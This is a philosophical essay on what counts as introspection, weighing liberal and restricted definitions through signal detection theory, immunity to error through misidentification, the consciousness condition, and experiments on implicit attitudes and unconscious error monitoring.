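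Snakes that detect infrared and bats that echolocate use very different organs, yet biologists compare them as perceivers. Perceivers form a functional kind, a class whose members belong together because of what they do. Fodor, the best-known defender of such kinds, argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that economics can have laws about monetary exchange even though exchanges have nothing interesting in common physically, since people may hand over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or sign a cheque. By that standard, a science can study things that share a function even if their mechanisms differ.

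Jaegwon Kim gave the standard reply in 1992. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite alone don't justify conclusions about all jade, and Kim thought that mental kinds with very different physical bases might have the same problem. This is Stoljar's worry in another form. A functional kind is useful only when having the function forces its members to be alike in further ways.

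Stoljar accepts that perception can be compared across systems. He describes a perceptual capacity as a specific way of representing certain objects and properties in the local environment, which is hardly narrower than the liberal definition of introspection. If he accepts that description, he cannot reject the liberal definition merely because its instances vary. He could answer that the study of perception already excludes some ways of getting information about the environment. For example, a driver who learns from the radio that the road ahead is closed has not perceived the closure. This is a fair answer, but it supports only a restriction on the process, not a restriction to conscious states, because psychologists study unconscious as well as conscious perception.

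A comparison with memory gives less support to a broad definition of introspection. Psychologists began with a broad notion of memory as keeping information for later, and discovered that it covered several systems. After brain surgery, the patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories of events, but he could still learn to trace a shape while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved from day to day without remembering that he had practised. Most of what psychologists now know about memory concerns a particular system rather than memory in general. The broad notion was still a good place to start, because nobody could have found the division without comparing cases on both sides of it.

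Kammerer and Frankish suggest a few findings that might hold of introspecting systems in general. A system gains most from representing patterns in its own states that are easy to detect, easy to change and good predictors of what it will do, so useful forms of introspection should tend to track such patterns. They also cite research on artificial systems which suggests that a machine open to attack may benefit from several independent monitors of the same processes, presumably because an intruder who disabled one would still have to deal with the others. *Introspective Attention, Part 2*, a post on the Brains blog, describes another problem that many introspecting minds would face. A visual experience has many features at once, so anyone who wants to think about one of them has to select it, and the post treats this selection as a form of attention.

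These hypotheses are of the right sort because, if they are true, researchers can apply them to introspecting systems they have not yet studied. Browning and Veit likewise hope for a general theory of a natural phenomenon that living and artificial systems may share. But the generalisations may turn out to be about something broader than introspection, in which case Stoljar would be right that researchers should study the broader class.

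### Two formal models

One of the two models that Dołęga uses to test the map shows how real this risk is. Signal detection theory began as a way of separating radar signals from noise, and Jorge Morales has proposed it as a theory of introspection. Suppose a person has to judge whether she is in pain. Her introspective system produces an internal response, which varies in strength from one occasion to the next because the system is noisy. When she is not in pain the responses follow a bell curve with mean μ₁, and when she is in pain they follow another with a higher mean μ₂. If both curves have the standard deviation σ, her sensitivity is

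*d*′ = (μ₂ − μ₁) / σ.

She judges that she is in pain whenever the response exceeds a threshold, the criterion *c*.

If *d*′ is 1 and the criterion is halfway between the means, she reports pain on about 69 per cent of the occasions when she has it and about 31 per cent of the occasions when she does not. If she lowers the criterion to μ₁, the figures rise to about 84 and 50 per cent. She reports more of her pains, but she is no better at telling pain from its absence. The same would be true of any animal or machine that classified noisy evidence about its own states. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* relies on distinctions of this kind when it proposes to compare introspective ability across very different systems.

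The same argument would apply to a radar operator, because the mathematics describes detectors of every kind, whether they point inwards or outwards. The success of the mathematics therefore shows that detection is a natural class, but not that introspection is one.

Dołęga's other model, the metacognitive network, is more specific to self-representation. It consists of two connected neural networks. One learns a perceptual task, such as deciding whether a light has flashed. The other compares the first network's input with its output and uses the mismatch to place a high or a low bet on whether the first network is right. Human subjects in some experiments bet on their own answers in the same way, and the model matches their performance closely. The second network represents the reliability of another part of the same system, and representing restaurants involves nothing comparable.

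The models are harder to place on Kammerer and Frankish's map than to describe. The metacognitive network seems easy to place. Dołęga counts it as indirect and inflexible, with output closer to belief than to sensation. Morales's model could be direct or indirect. It looks direct if one stresses the internal response, which depends on the strength of the experience, but inferential if one stresses the judgement, which depends on where the criterion lies. Several different devices could therefore fit the same model, and models will tend to cover blurred regions of the map rather than single points. Dołęga does not think this threatens the framework, and suggests adding dimensions such as reliability and how far a device distorts what it represents.

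The result bears on Spener's doubt that such an ambitious map is feasible. If a single model is compatible with several devices, two theories can be close together on the map even though they describe different mechanisms, and what a researcher learns about one mechanism may not apply to the other. A map of this sort is useful for comparing what theories are committed to. To answer Stoljar, though, someone would need assurance that neighbouring devices have much in common, and the map doesn't provide it.

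### Is the restricted class any more natural?

Stoljar argues that the liberal definition fails to pick out a natural class, but does not argue that his own picks one out. He calls his two restrictions "reasonable" and gives an example of two minds that would satisfy them.

The restriction to "distinctive" processes is negative, since it requires only that a process differ from the perception and inference people use on others. Negative descriptions often cover mixed groups. Invertebrates, for example, are animals without a backbone, and a zoologist who has studied only jellyfish can predict little about beetles. Similarly, a Russellian mind and a mind with Armstrong's scanner are alike in that neither has to watch its own behaviour, but philosophers who worked out how acquaintance operates would know no more about the scanner. Adding the same restriction to one of the parodies does not rescue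 it, because a study of the ways of representing Suzi Quatro that nobody uses for other singers would be as hopeless as a study of quatrospection.

Within a single species, the description might still lead researchers to one thing. If humans had a single mechanism that served only to represent their own conscious states, looking for a distinctive process would be a good way to find it. But Christopher Hill and Jesse Prinz think that human introspection divides into many processes, and Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it is radically disunified. Spener's own theory is a pluralist account of introspective access. If any of them is right, the restricted definition may cover a mix of different processes even in humans.

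Wayne Wu's *Movements of the Mind. Post 5* discusses judgements of visual blur, which are arguably reliable, since glasses prescribed on the basis of them work. On Wu's account, a person may make such a judgement by comparing what she now sees with what she remembers. Two people who disagree about blur may then be bringing different assumptions to the comparison, and neither need have a faulty capacity for introspection. Such a judgement concerns a conscious experience, and most people would call it introspective, yet it draws on memory and background assumptions that people also use in thinking about the rest of the world. To apply Stoljar's definition to it, one would have to decide how much of a process must be distinctive for it to count as introspection.

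The consciousness condition has a better chance of making the class natural. *Introspection and Consciousness*, a 2012 volume that Stoljar edited with Declan Smithies, starts from the questions of what makes introspection a distinctive way of knowing one's own conscious states and what consciousness must be if people can know about it in that way. If the answer to both is that conscious states are open to introspection because they are conscious, then the target would explain the process, and the restricted class would have an underlying unity, unlike an arbitrary class such as events on Tuesdays. This would be a strong reason to prefer Stoljar's definition, but it depends on a theory of consciousness that he does not supply in his commentary, and on which sense of "conscious" he intends. In the access sense, a conscious state is already available for reasoning and report, so a mind may need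 only a small further step to represent that it is in that state, and very different minds might take much the same step.

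## Other restrictions and the meanings of "distinct"

Many definitions lie between the liberal one and Stoljar's. Eric Schwitzgebel's entry on introspection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions that a philosopher might impose. Schwitzgebel thinks few philosophers of mind would call a process introspective unless it met some version of the first three. Philosophers disagree about the other three.

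| Condition | What it requires | Something it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Mentality | The process yields judgements about one's mind and not, at least directly, about anything else. | Knowing that one's arms are crossed (as opposed to having the feeling that they are) |
| First person | It yields judgements about one's own mind only, at least directly. | Inferring that one is happy from one's smile, as one would with anybody |
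| Temporal proximity | It concerns one's mental life now or within a moment of now. | Knowing that one was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk |
| Directness | It does not go through observation of the world plus theory. | Seeing a car twenty feet away and concluding that one must be having a visual experience |
| Detection | The state exists before the judgement about it. | Telling oneself in inner speech that one is using inner speech |
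| Effort | It takes a special act of reflection. | Constant, automatic monitoring of one part of the brain by another |

The liberal definition includes roughly the mentality condition and a loose version of temporal proximity, since its "current" states can include beliefs held for years. Stoljar adds the first-person condition. He also adopts part of the directness condition, because he excludes outward perception and inference from behaviour.

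Neither side requires introspection to involve detection or effort. Philosophers who think that conscious experience involves constant self-monitoring may reject the effort condition, and those who think that thoughts about one's own mind can make themselves true may reject the detection condition. Both sides have good reason to leave these conditions out, because including either would settle a dispute about how human introspection works merely by defining the term.

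Alex Byrne proposes a much weaker restriction. In *Introspection and Evidence*, he uses "introspection" for whatever *unaided* means a person has of knowing her present mental states. This excludes being told that one is angry, reading it off a brain scanner, or remembering that one went to bed angry and that one's anger always lasts until morning. But it allows for the view Byrne finds in Ryle, that people find out about themselves in the same way they find out about others. The woman in the argument would introspect if she inferred her anger from her raised voice, but not if she took her friend's word for it.

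"Unaided" also excludes the scientist with her brain images, as Kammerer and Frankish wanted, and it does so without appealing to the state of technology. But it excludes the introspective prostheses they hope for. This restriction is also hard to apply to a machine, because its designers could describe an internal log either as part of its mind or as a tool it consults.

### Peculiar and privileged access

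Smithies argues in *A Simple Theory of Introspection* that subject matter alone cannot define introspection, because then every way of knowing one's own mind would count as introspection. A defender of the liberal definition can reply that these ways of knowing still differ, as different kinds of introspection. Anyone who agrees with Smithies, as Stoljar in effect does, has to say how introspection differs from other ways of knowing one's own mind.

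Byrne describes two kinds of access that could make introspection distinct. A person has *peculiar access* to her mental states if she can know about them in a way that she cannot know about anyone else's. Byrne can find out that another person has an itch by observing her behaviour, noticing a recent insect bite or being told by her. He needs none of this to find out that he has an itch himself. A person has *privileged access* if her beliefs about her own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's.

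People have privileged access if they judge their own mental states better than other people's, so they can have it and still judge their own badly. Byrne imagines a novice astronomer who often mistakes stars for planets. He is a poor judge of whether he is seeing a planet, but a worse judge of whether his colleague is, because her eyes may be closed or her telescope may point somewhere else. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) sets a higher standard by also comparing beliefs about one's own mind with beliefs about everyday objects, and the novice might not meet it.

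Neither kind of access guarantees the other. Donald Davidson suggested that people speak with authority about their own thoughts because they usually know them without relying on evidence, and so avoid the mistakes that evidence can lead to. Byrne replies with the example of a clairvoyant who also relies on no evidence. The names of the horses he expects to win pop into his head, and he could be wrong most of the time. A method that works only on oneself could be just as unreliable.

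Privileged access can also come from ordinary methods. According to MIT course notes on Ryle, even if people know themselves the way they know others, they generally have more evidence about themselves, because they have spent more time in their own company than in anyone else's.

### Three readings of the distinctness condition

Stoljar requires introspection to be distinct from the processes people use to learn about others' minds, and this could mean three things. On the *mechanism* reading, introspection must use a different part or operation of the mind. On the *source* reading, it must use a kind of information that the person lacks about everyone else. On the *reliability* reading, it must give better results, which amounts to privileged access. Either a special mechanism or a special source could give a person peculiar access.

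Suppose the woman in the argument has a single mindreading system. She uses it to infer her brother's anger from his frown and clipped sentences, and her own anger from her pounding heart and inner speech ("How dare he?"). She does not introspect on the mechanism reading, because she uses the same mechanism for both inferences, but she does on the source reading, because she can't hear her brother's inner speech as she hears her own.

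This may not make her results any better. If she likes to think of herself as a calm person, she may think "I'm only disappointed" in inner speech, and the system may then be right about her brother but wrong about her. She would then meet the source reading but fail the reliability reading.

Carruthers thinks people are rather like this. He makes an exception for sensory states such as inner speech, but Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Opacity of Mind*, a review of his book, points out that the mindreading system he posits also contributes to knowledge of these. Even there, the mechanism is partly shared and only the source is special. Kammerer and Frankish allow for the same combination, since on their view a theory-of-mind module might have internal access to the mind it belongs to, or might have to rely on behaviour.

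Byrne's transparency rule combines the features differently. In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), by Byrne and Boyle, Byrne discusses a man who believes, on a fortune-teller's word, that he will meet a beautiful stranger. Following the rule, the man reasons:

1. I will meet a beautiful stranger.
2. So I believe that I will meet a beautiful stranger.

This is a very bad argument. The premise doesn't entail the conclusion or make it probable, and here the premise is also false and unjustified. But nobody can reason from a premise without believing it, and if the man believes the premise, the conclusion is true. Byrne calls such reasoning "strongly self-verifying". The conclusion can be false only if the man loses the belief in the instant before he draws it.

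The rule is therefore extremely reliable, though only for his own beliefs. It fails the mechanism reading because it uses only abilities that people need anyway for learning about other things, an economy that is part of Byrne's case for the theory. Whether it passes the source reading is unclear. The man's premise is about a stranger, and the fortune-teller has the same information, but only the man can use it in this way to find out what *he* believes.

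Richard Moran denies that inference is involved. He thinks that in the central cases people know what they believe by making up their minds, which nobody can do for someone else. If he is right, the mechanism isn't shared. The debate continues, and Byrne (2026) answers the latest objections in *Replies to Moran, Gallois, and Bar-On and Johnson*.

Stoljar does not say which reading he intends, but his wording fits the source reading best. He says that people learn about others through outward perception and inferences with premises about behaviour, and that the extra method relies on neither. This seems to allow the extra method to use inferences with other premises. Byrne discusses an example of Krista Lawlor's in which Katherine, putting away her son's outgrown clothes, lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She feels something like envy when she learns that an acquaintance is pregnant,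 and concludes that she wants another child. Her premises are mostly about memories and feelings, so her inference could count as distinctive, even if she would reason in the same way about a friend who had confided the same feelings.

Byrne points out that Katherine must already know what she is remembering and feeling. Not all self-knowledge can come from this kind of inference, because the inference requires some self-knowledge to begin with.

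*Calibrating Introspection* raises a more general difficulty. If introspection is defined by its contrast with other ways of forming judgements, and those are imprecise, then the definition will be imprecise too. In Stoljar's case, the imprecise phrase is "kinds of perception or inference". Katherine's reasoning is the same kind as her reasoning about a friend if kinds are distinguished by the form of the reasoning, but a different kind if they are distinguished by where she gets her premises.

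### Someone is hungry, but is it me?

Some philosophers think introspection is special because it rules out mistaking someone else's state for one's own. They usually trace the idea to a passage in Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, which *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media* quotes. After an accident, a man might feel a pain in his arm, see his neighbour's broken arm beside him and mistake it for his own. But if he says that he has toothache, it makes no sense to ask whether he is sure that *he* is the one in pain.

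Sydney Shoemaker developed the point with an example that Zakharova also uses. It makes no sense for a person who has her usual access to her hunger to think, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" She may mistake nerves for hunger, but she can't be right that somebody is hungry and wrong only about who it is. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. It differs from reliability, since a person who constantly confused hunger with nerves would still have it.

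The woman who judges her anger by her voice could be wrong about whose anger she is hearing. If she heard a recording of the quarrel, she might be sure that someone was furious but unsure whether it was she or her sister. The creature that sees red when it is angry could make the same mistake without noticing. If its monitoring system mistook a neighbour's shouting for its own, it would see red and conclude that it was angry.

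On Shoemaker's account, the immunity comes from the way introspective beliefs arise. If a person has the concepts of hunger and of herself, her being hungry directly produces her belief that she is hungry. She does not first find a hungry person and then identify that person as herself. *Self-Consciousness and Immunity* (2011) puts his view in terms of a tautology: to be aware, in this way, that there is pain is already to be aware that it is one's own.

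Gareth Evans agreed that no identification takes place but thought error was still possible in strange circumstances. Suppose surgeons connected the nerves in a neighbour's arm to a woman's brain, and she felt an arm bend and thought, "My arm is bending." According to Zakharova, Shoemaker would say that if this mistake is possible, the thought must have relied on an identification and so was never immune. Evans would say that the woman has only something that resembles proprioception. Her information comes from the wrong body, and her use of "I" fails to pick her out properly.

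Zakharova finds most agreement on another idea that goes back to Evans, that immunity depends on *self-specifying* information. When a person learns from such information that something is happening, she needs no further belief to know whom it is happening to. For example, a woman who feels her arm move does not first have to believe that she is the one feeling it. Self-specifying information either can only be about the person who has it or comes to her from her own point of view, as information about her limbs does.

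Whether a definition of introspection should require immunity depends on how strong the immunity must be. A review of the essay collection *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions Shoemaker's distinction between logical immunity and *de facto* immunity, which depends on contingent circumstances. People's sense of their own limbs has at most *de facto* immunity, because their nerves happen to connect only to their own limbs. If introspection required logical immunity, Armstrong's inner scanner would not count, since it could in principle be linked to another mind. Research should determine whether humans have such a scanner, and a definition should not rule it out in advance. *De facto* immunity is a more reasonable requirement, but an engineer could easily meet it by connecting a monitor to only one system.

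### Does introspection need a lasting subject?

Zakharova thinks the liberal definition leaves out the subject who does the introspecting. She offers three arguments, each meant to work even if the previous one fails. They target language models, but their premises are general.

Zakharova first argues that introspection takes time, so whoever has the mental state must still be there to make the judgement. She uses Derek Parfit's account of what makes a subject persist, which requires overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires with the right kind of cause. A written record of earlier events is not enough. She compares such a record to the diary of a fictional character, which may read as deeply introspective although the character does not exist and has never introspected. The author may have introspected while writing it, but readers could not tell that from the diary.

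Zakharova expects the reply that a subject who existed only for a moment could still introspect, but she does not rebut it. The reply seems correct. A person who forgets everything after half a minute can still notice that her toe hurts. On theories that treat introspection as detection, the judgement follows the state after only a brief delay. On Smithies's theory, being in pain is enough to put a person in a position to know that she is in pain. The state and the representation of it must belong to the same subject, but the liberal definition already requires this with the words "its own". A longer-lasting subject matters more for other kinds of self-knowledge, such as knowing one's character.

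Her second argument is that introspection must be immune to error through misidentification. Suppose someone writes a paragraph about elephants and then judges, from the text alone, whether she was anxious or confident when she wrote it. She may well be right, but she would have judged a stranger's paragraph the same way, and she could sensibly wonder whether the paragraph is hers. Zakharova makes the same objection to an experiment in which a language model estimated one of its own settings from text it had produced.

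The example does not refute Kammerer and Frankish, who knowingly include inferences from behaviour. It is more useful to Stoljar, because it gives a more exact reason than the word "distinctive" for excluding such inferences. They rely on information that could just as easily have been about somebody else. But this reason counts only against systems that rely on public evidence, so it would not exclude even a very simple monitor that receives information from only one mind.

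Zakharova's third argument uses her network of thermostats, which monitors itself without introspecting. If Kammerer and Frankish reply that thermostats have no mental states, she answers that the only difference is then in what is monitored, since a system with mental states could monitor them by exactly the same mechanism.

She is right about that, but the objection is weak. A camera works the same way whether it is pointed at a face or a wall, but only the picture of the face is a portrait. The distinctness condition would not exclude the thermostats either, because the network monitors itself by a process that it uses on nothing else, and its information concerns only its own house. Only the restriction on the target excludes the network. The liberal definition excludes it because its states are not mental, and Stoljar's also because they are not conscious. Anyone who credits thermostats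 with very simple beliefs would have to accept that, on the liberal definition, a network that monitored those beliefs would be introspecting.

### Whose processes count?

Two invented cases, involving machines with identical self-monitors, pose a problem for the mechanism reading. When either machine is torn between two plans, its monitor registers the conflict and the machine slows down. The second machine also uses its monitor to understand others. To predict how a rival will react to an offer, it feeds a description of the rival's situation into its own decision system, keeps the result from affecting its behaviour, and lets the monitor register the resulting state. If the monitor registers a conflict, the machine predicts that the rival will hesitate.

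When the two machines detect their own indecision, the same thing happens inside them. Yet on the mechanism reading only the first machine introspects, because the second uses the same monitor on others. This reading also implies that the first machine would stop introspecting if engineers gave it the ability to simulate its rivals, which can't be right, because the way it monitors itself wouldn't have changed. The problem may also arise for people, since some philosophers and psychologists believe that we understand others partly by simulating them.

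Schwitzgebel's wording suggests a solution. He requires an introspective process to yield judgements only about one's own mind and not, or "at least not directly", about anyone else's. The second machine's monitor registers only the machine's own states, some of which are produced by pretence. Attributing such a state to the rival is a further step, which the machine could get wrong even if the monitor worked perfectly. If the monitor alone is the introspective process, both machines introspect. The source reading also implies that both introspect, because no information from inside the rival reaches the monitor.

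Stoljar's definition of "distinctive" refers to the methods "we use" on others, which can be read in two ways. The readings give different results for a creature that has always lived alone, represents no minds but its own, and has no inner monitor. The creature notices that it keeps circling its food store and infers that it is hungry. If "we" means humans, its method is not distinctive, since people routinely draw such conclusions about each other. If each system is compared with itself, any method the creature uses on itself is distinctive, because it uses none on others. On that reading, it would count as introspecting only until it met another creature and began to draw the same conclusions about it.

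Stoljar's text supports both interpretations. His definition says "we", but he introduces it by contrasting how "we and other cognitive systems" represent the states of others with how we represent our own. Taking humans as the standard has odd results for other species. If members of some species could sense the electrical activity in each other's brains, and used the same sense on their own, they would count as introspecting merely because humans lack that sense. Kammerer and Frankish wanted to avoid this kind of human-centred assumption.

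A better standard is whether a system could use the process on others, even if it never does. Byrne already defines peculiar access this way, as a method that a person cannot use on others. The 2014 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also mentions a stricter option, which requires a type of process that "can only yield knowledge" of one's own current states. The solitary creature could apply its reasoning about food stores to a neighbour if it had one, so it does not introspect, whether or not a neighbour arrives. Neither machine could use its monitor on a rival, so both introspect.

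"Could" needs a limit, because with enough rewiring almost any monitor could receive signals from another mind. The natural limit is what the system can do as it is currently built. By that standard, Armstrong's scanner qualifies in an ordinary person but would stop qualifying if surgeons also connected it to someone else's brain. Schwitzgebel notes that philosophers disagree about how to interpret wired-together brains, so a definition that leaves such cases in doubt is no less clear about them than the ordinary concept is.

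On this reading, the distinctness condition mainly concerns where a process can get its information. It comes close to requiring *de facto* immunity to error through misidentification, and a shared mechanism does not automatically violate it. Suppose a woman uses the same mindreading system on herself and her brother, but the system can access her inner speech and no one else's. She may then have a distinctive way of knowing that she is angry. So evidence that people have no separate mechanism for self-knowledge would not be enough to show that they fail the condition.

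## Must introspected states be conscious?

Ordinary usage favours the consciousness condition. People talk of introspecting pains, moods and passing thoughts, and it would be odd to say that someone had introspected a resentment she never felt. Many scientists share this intuition. Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, grant that introspection without consciousness is hard to imagine, but argue that some self-monitoring is unconscious.

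The best argument for the condition is based on how people learn about their unconscious states. Suppose a therapist points out to a man that he changes the subject whenever his brother's success comes up, and the man accepts that he envies his brother. He is right, but he learned this from the same evidence the therapist used. Similarly, people with blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex, can locate and sometimes identify things they deny seeing. If their remaining vision is unconscious (some researchers think it is conscious but very faint), they learn that they have it from their test scores. If people can only learn of unconscious states in such ways, it seems natural to reserve the word "introspection" for conscious ones.

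But this argument makes the consciousness condition redundant. The man learned of his envy as he might have learned of a friend's, so the distinctness condition already excludes his case from introspection. The consciousness condition makes a difference only if someone can learn of an unconscious state by a distinctive process. Whether anyone can depends partly on what "conscious" means.

### Which sense of "conscious"?

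Stoljar leaves this open. He asks only for a sense that illusionists can accept, since they think no state is phenomenally conscious.

The phenomenal sense best fits the intuition about the unfelt resentment, but it fits thoughts less well. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything it is like to think that the bank is closed, beyond the inner speech or images that may accompany the thought. If there is not, then on the phenomenal sense a person could not introspect that thought even while she was having it.

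Access consciousness is the obvious neutral sense of "conscious" to use here. But its definition includes being "available for report", which is ambiguous. A woman may be able to report that the bank is closed, or that she *believes* it is closed. If a conscious state had to be available in the second way, only states that people could already report as their own would be conscious, and requiring introspected states to be conscious would amount to little more than requiring that people be able to introspect them. It is better to require only that the content be available, though this leaves open how readily available it must be.

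### Beliefs that are not in mind

Standing beliefs, which the liberal definition includes, are a hard case for the consciousness condition. Suppose a woman believes that her grandmother was born in Cork but has not thought about it for months. If someone asks whether she believes it, she can say yes at once, without studying her own behaviour. Yet before the question, there was nothing it was like for her to have the belief, and it was not affecting what she did. Much of the philosophical literature on self-knowledge is about cases like this.

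A defender of the consciousness condition can reply that the question brings the belief to mind, so the person asked introspects a conscious judgement that her grandmother was born in Cork. But someone can make a judgement without having already held the belief. Asked whether seven times 48 is less than 400, she would also say yes, although she had probably never considered it. She therefore needs a further step to conclude that she already believed her grandmother was born in Cork, perhaps relying on a sense of remembering. On this account, people introspect their current thoughts but only infer their long-held beliefs. The account is coherent, but it excludes one of the most discussed kinds of self-knowledge from introspection.

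The reply also depends on how human memory works. A machine might use an index of its stored beliefs to report that it holds a belief, without retrieving the belief itself.

Someone could instead count a state as conscious if it can easily come to mind. Freud called such states "preconscious" and distinguished them from repressed ones. This reading includes the belief about Cork and excludes the man's envy, at least until therapy teaches him to feel it when his brother telephones. This is the most plausible version of the consciousness condition, though its boundary is vague. It also weakens the contrast with the liberal definition, because most of the standing states that Kammerer and Frankish wanted to include would count as conscious.

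### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

Implicit attitudes are spontaneous evaluations that psychologists measure indirectly, most often with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). A person taking the test uses two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as she can. If she is faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, her score indicates a preference for White people. Many psychologists took these attitudes to be unconscious, partly because IAT scores correlate weakly with what people say they feel (0.24 in one meta-analysis).

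In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their scores on Implicit Association Tests (IATs). Goedderz (2023) describes the procedure in a dissertation that builds on their work. Participants first rated how warmly they felt towards several social groups. They then predicted their scores on five IATs, which compared ordinary White adults with Black people, Latinos, Asians, children and celebrities. Finally they took all five tests. The researchers correlated each person's five predictions with her five scores, to see whether someone who expected a stronger bias against one group than another had it. Across four studies the average correlation was 0.54. It was about the same whether the researchers described implicit attitudes as people's true attitudes or as associations learned from their culture, and however much experience participants had with the test. The warmth ratings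 matched the scores less well than the predictions did.

Participants were much worse at comparing themselves with others. On average they thought they were less biased than the other participants, which cannot be true of a whole group. They seemed to know roughly which of their own biases were strongest, but not how those biases compared with other people's.

The participants might, however, have been predicting what anyone in their culture would score. To check, Hahn and colleagues compared each person's scores with the predictions of another participant chosen at random. Those predictions were fairly accurate, so shared knowledge explained part of the accuracy, but people's own predictions were better. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found the same when they asked people to predict their scores on five tests of gender stereotypes.

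The basic result has replicated well. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 exact replications, all of which found accurate predictions. The average correlation was 0.56 after a statistical correction. It was higher in laboratory studies (0.61) than online (0.37), and higher among students (0.60) than in the general public (0.36). But Hahn conducted or closely supervised all 17 studies, so they were not independent.

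A person could predict her implicit attitude scores better than a stranger can without introspecting those attitudes, because she knows more about her own opinions, friends and upbringing and could infer her scores from those. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, which follows earlier tests in Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris's *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* (2024), tried to remove this information. In eight experiments with 6,794 participants, the researchers created new attitudes and pushed people's implicit and explicit evaluations in opposite directions. On average, people's predictions went in the same direction as their explicit evaluations rather than their implicit ones. Predictions tracked implicit scores moderately well among people whose two evaluations still agreed (a standardised coefficient of 0.35), but the coefficient was only 0.06 among those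 whose evaluations differed.

These experiments make inference the more likely explanation, but they don't rule out introspection of older attitudes. In Goedderz's framework, accuracy depends on how strong a person's spontaneous reaction is and whether she attends to it. An attitude that experimenters created minutes ago may be too weak to notice, whereas someone may feel definite unease about a group she has known of all her life.

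If people infer their implicit attitudes, the attitudes fail the distinctness condition and give no reason to drop the consciousness condition. If people introspect them, the attitudes would be a counterexample to the consciousness condition only if they were unconscious. Goedderz and colleagues take accurate prediction as evidence that the attitudes were largely accessible to consciousness all along. *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* (Gawronski and Corneille, 2024) also finds surprisingly little strong evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes.

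If "conscious" means available for report, it is reasonable to conclude that a state someone successfully reports was conscious. But if psychologists always treat successful self-report as proof of this, no experiment could reveal an introspected unconscious state. When someone reports a lasting attitude, it may be more accurate to say that they notice a conscious twinge of unease and infer the attitude that caused it.

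### Judging one's answers about unseen digits

Charles and colleagues looked for unconscious self-monitoring in a task where people could make mistakes about digits they had not seen. A digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) appeared for 16 milliseconds, and a ring of letters masked it 16 to 100 milliseconds after its onset. Participants pressed a key to say whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. They then said whether they had seen it and whether they thought their answer was right, guessing if necessary. Each of the two experiments had usable data from 13 people. In the first, a harsh sound followed any answer that took longer than 550 milliseconds.

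The researchers used meta-*d*′, a relative of the sensitivity measure *d*′, to measure how well people judged their own answers. A person's meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ she would need in the main task to judge her answers as well as she does, if she used the same information to answer and to judge. A meta-*d*′ of zero means she cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

In Charles and colleagues' first experiment, people who said they had not seen the digit were no better than chance at comparing it with 5, yet they could tell somewhat better than chance whether they had answered correctly. In the second experiment, with less time pressure, they were above chance at both. A brain signal that usually follows a mistake within about a tenth of a second appeared only when people had seen the digit, even when the researchers compared seen and unseen digits with the same 50-millisecond delay.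 They therefore proposed two mechanisms, a conscious one that evaluates a particular response and an unconscious one that estimates how likely it is to be right.

The review *Working Memory and Consciousness* cites later work by Charles that fits this proposal. In that work, people with schizophrenia were impaired at monitoring their errors consciously but not unconsciously. Dehaene (2026), a co-author of the original study, still lists unconscious error detection among nonconscious processes in his lecture slides.

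Researchers have reported something similar outside perception. *Blind Insight* describes 33 people who did no better than chance at judging which items followed a set of grammatical rules, but whose confidence still gave some indication of when they were right. Oddly, they were right about half the time when they had some confidence and less than half the time when they thought they were guessing. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, experimenters secretly altered some of the participants' answers to political questions. Of the participants who noticed neither of two alterations, 60 per cent were less confident in the altered answers than in the unaltered ones.

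The main objection to such studies is that participants may call a digit "unseen" when they saw it faintly. Charles's participants were cautious, and said "seen" on only 3 or 4 per cent of the trials without a digit. On the signal detection model, someone who says "seen" on 3 per cent of blank trials has set her criterion about 1.9 standard deviations above the average signal on those trials. If a digit raises the signal by one standard deviation, she will say "seen" on only about 19 per cent of the trials with a digit. She will call the rest unseen, even though she may have had a faint experience on many of them.

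This problem is smallest at the shortest delay, where people could not tell better than chance whether a digit was present, but the evidence there is weak. In the first experiment, their judgements of their own answers were still slightly better than chance (*p* = 0.032). For the second, the researchers report better-than-chance judgements only at longer delays.

In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) designed a test that avoids the criterion. On each trial, nine observers looked at two brief displays, one with a faint striped patch between two masks and the other with only the masks. They said which way the patch tilted in each display and bet on the answer they felt surer of. If they had perceived the tilt without any awareness, they should have judged it better than chance but bet at random. The observers bet better than chance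 as soon as they could judge the tilt. When they got 75 per cent of the tilts right, they bet on the display with the patch about 69 per cent of the time. Even a mathematically ideal observer would bet less accurately than it judged tilt, because the bet depends on two noisy displays.

Peters and Lau define awareness as being able to tell introspectively that one's judgement is better than a guess made when there was nothing to see. This makes even an accurate hunch with no visual feeling conscious. Charles's participants had such hunches, so they would have been conscious of something on the "unseen" trials, and metacognition without awareness would be impossible by definition. Peters and Lau admit that the issue is partly one of terminology. They also got the same pattern in a control study that asked people which display looked more *visible*, though people could in principle make that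 choice on a hunch too.

Confidence and visibility are not always interchangeable. In *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, people rated either how clearly they had seen a pattern or how sure they were of its tilt. Confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better than visibility ratings did (1.2 against 0.5 on a measure like meta-*d*′). So a person's report of what she saw can leave out something she knows about how well she is doing.

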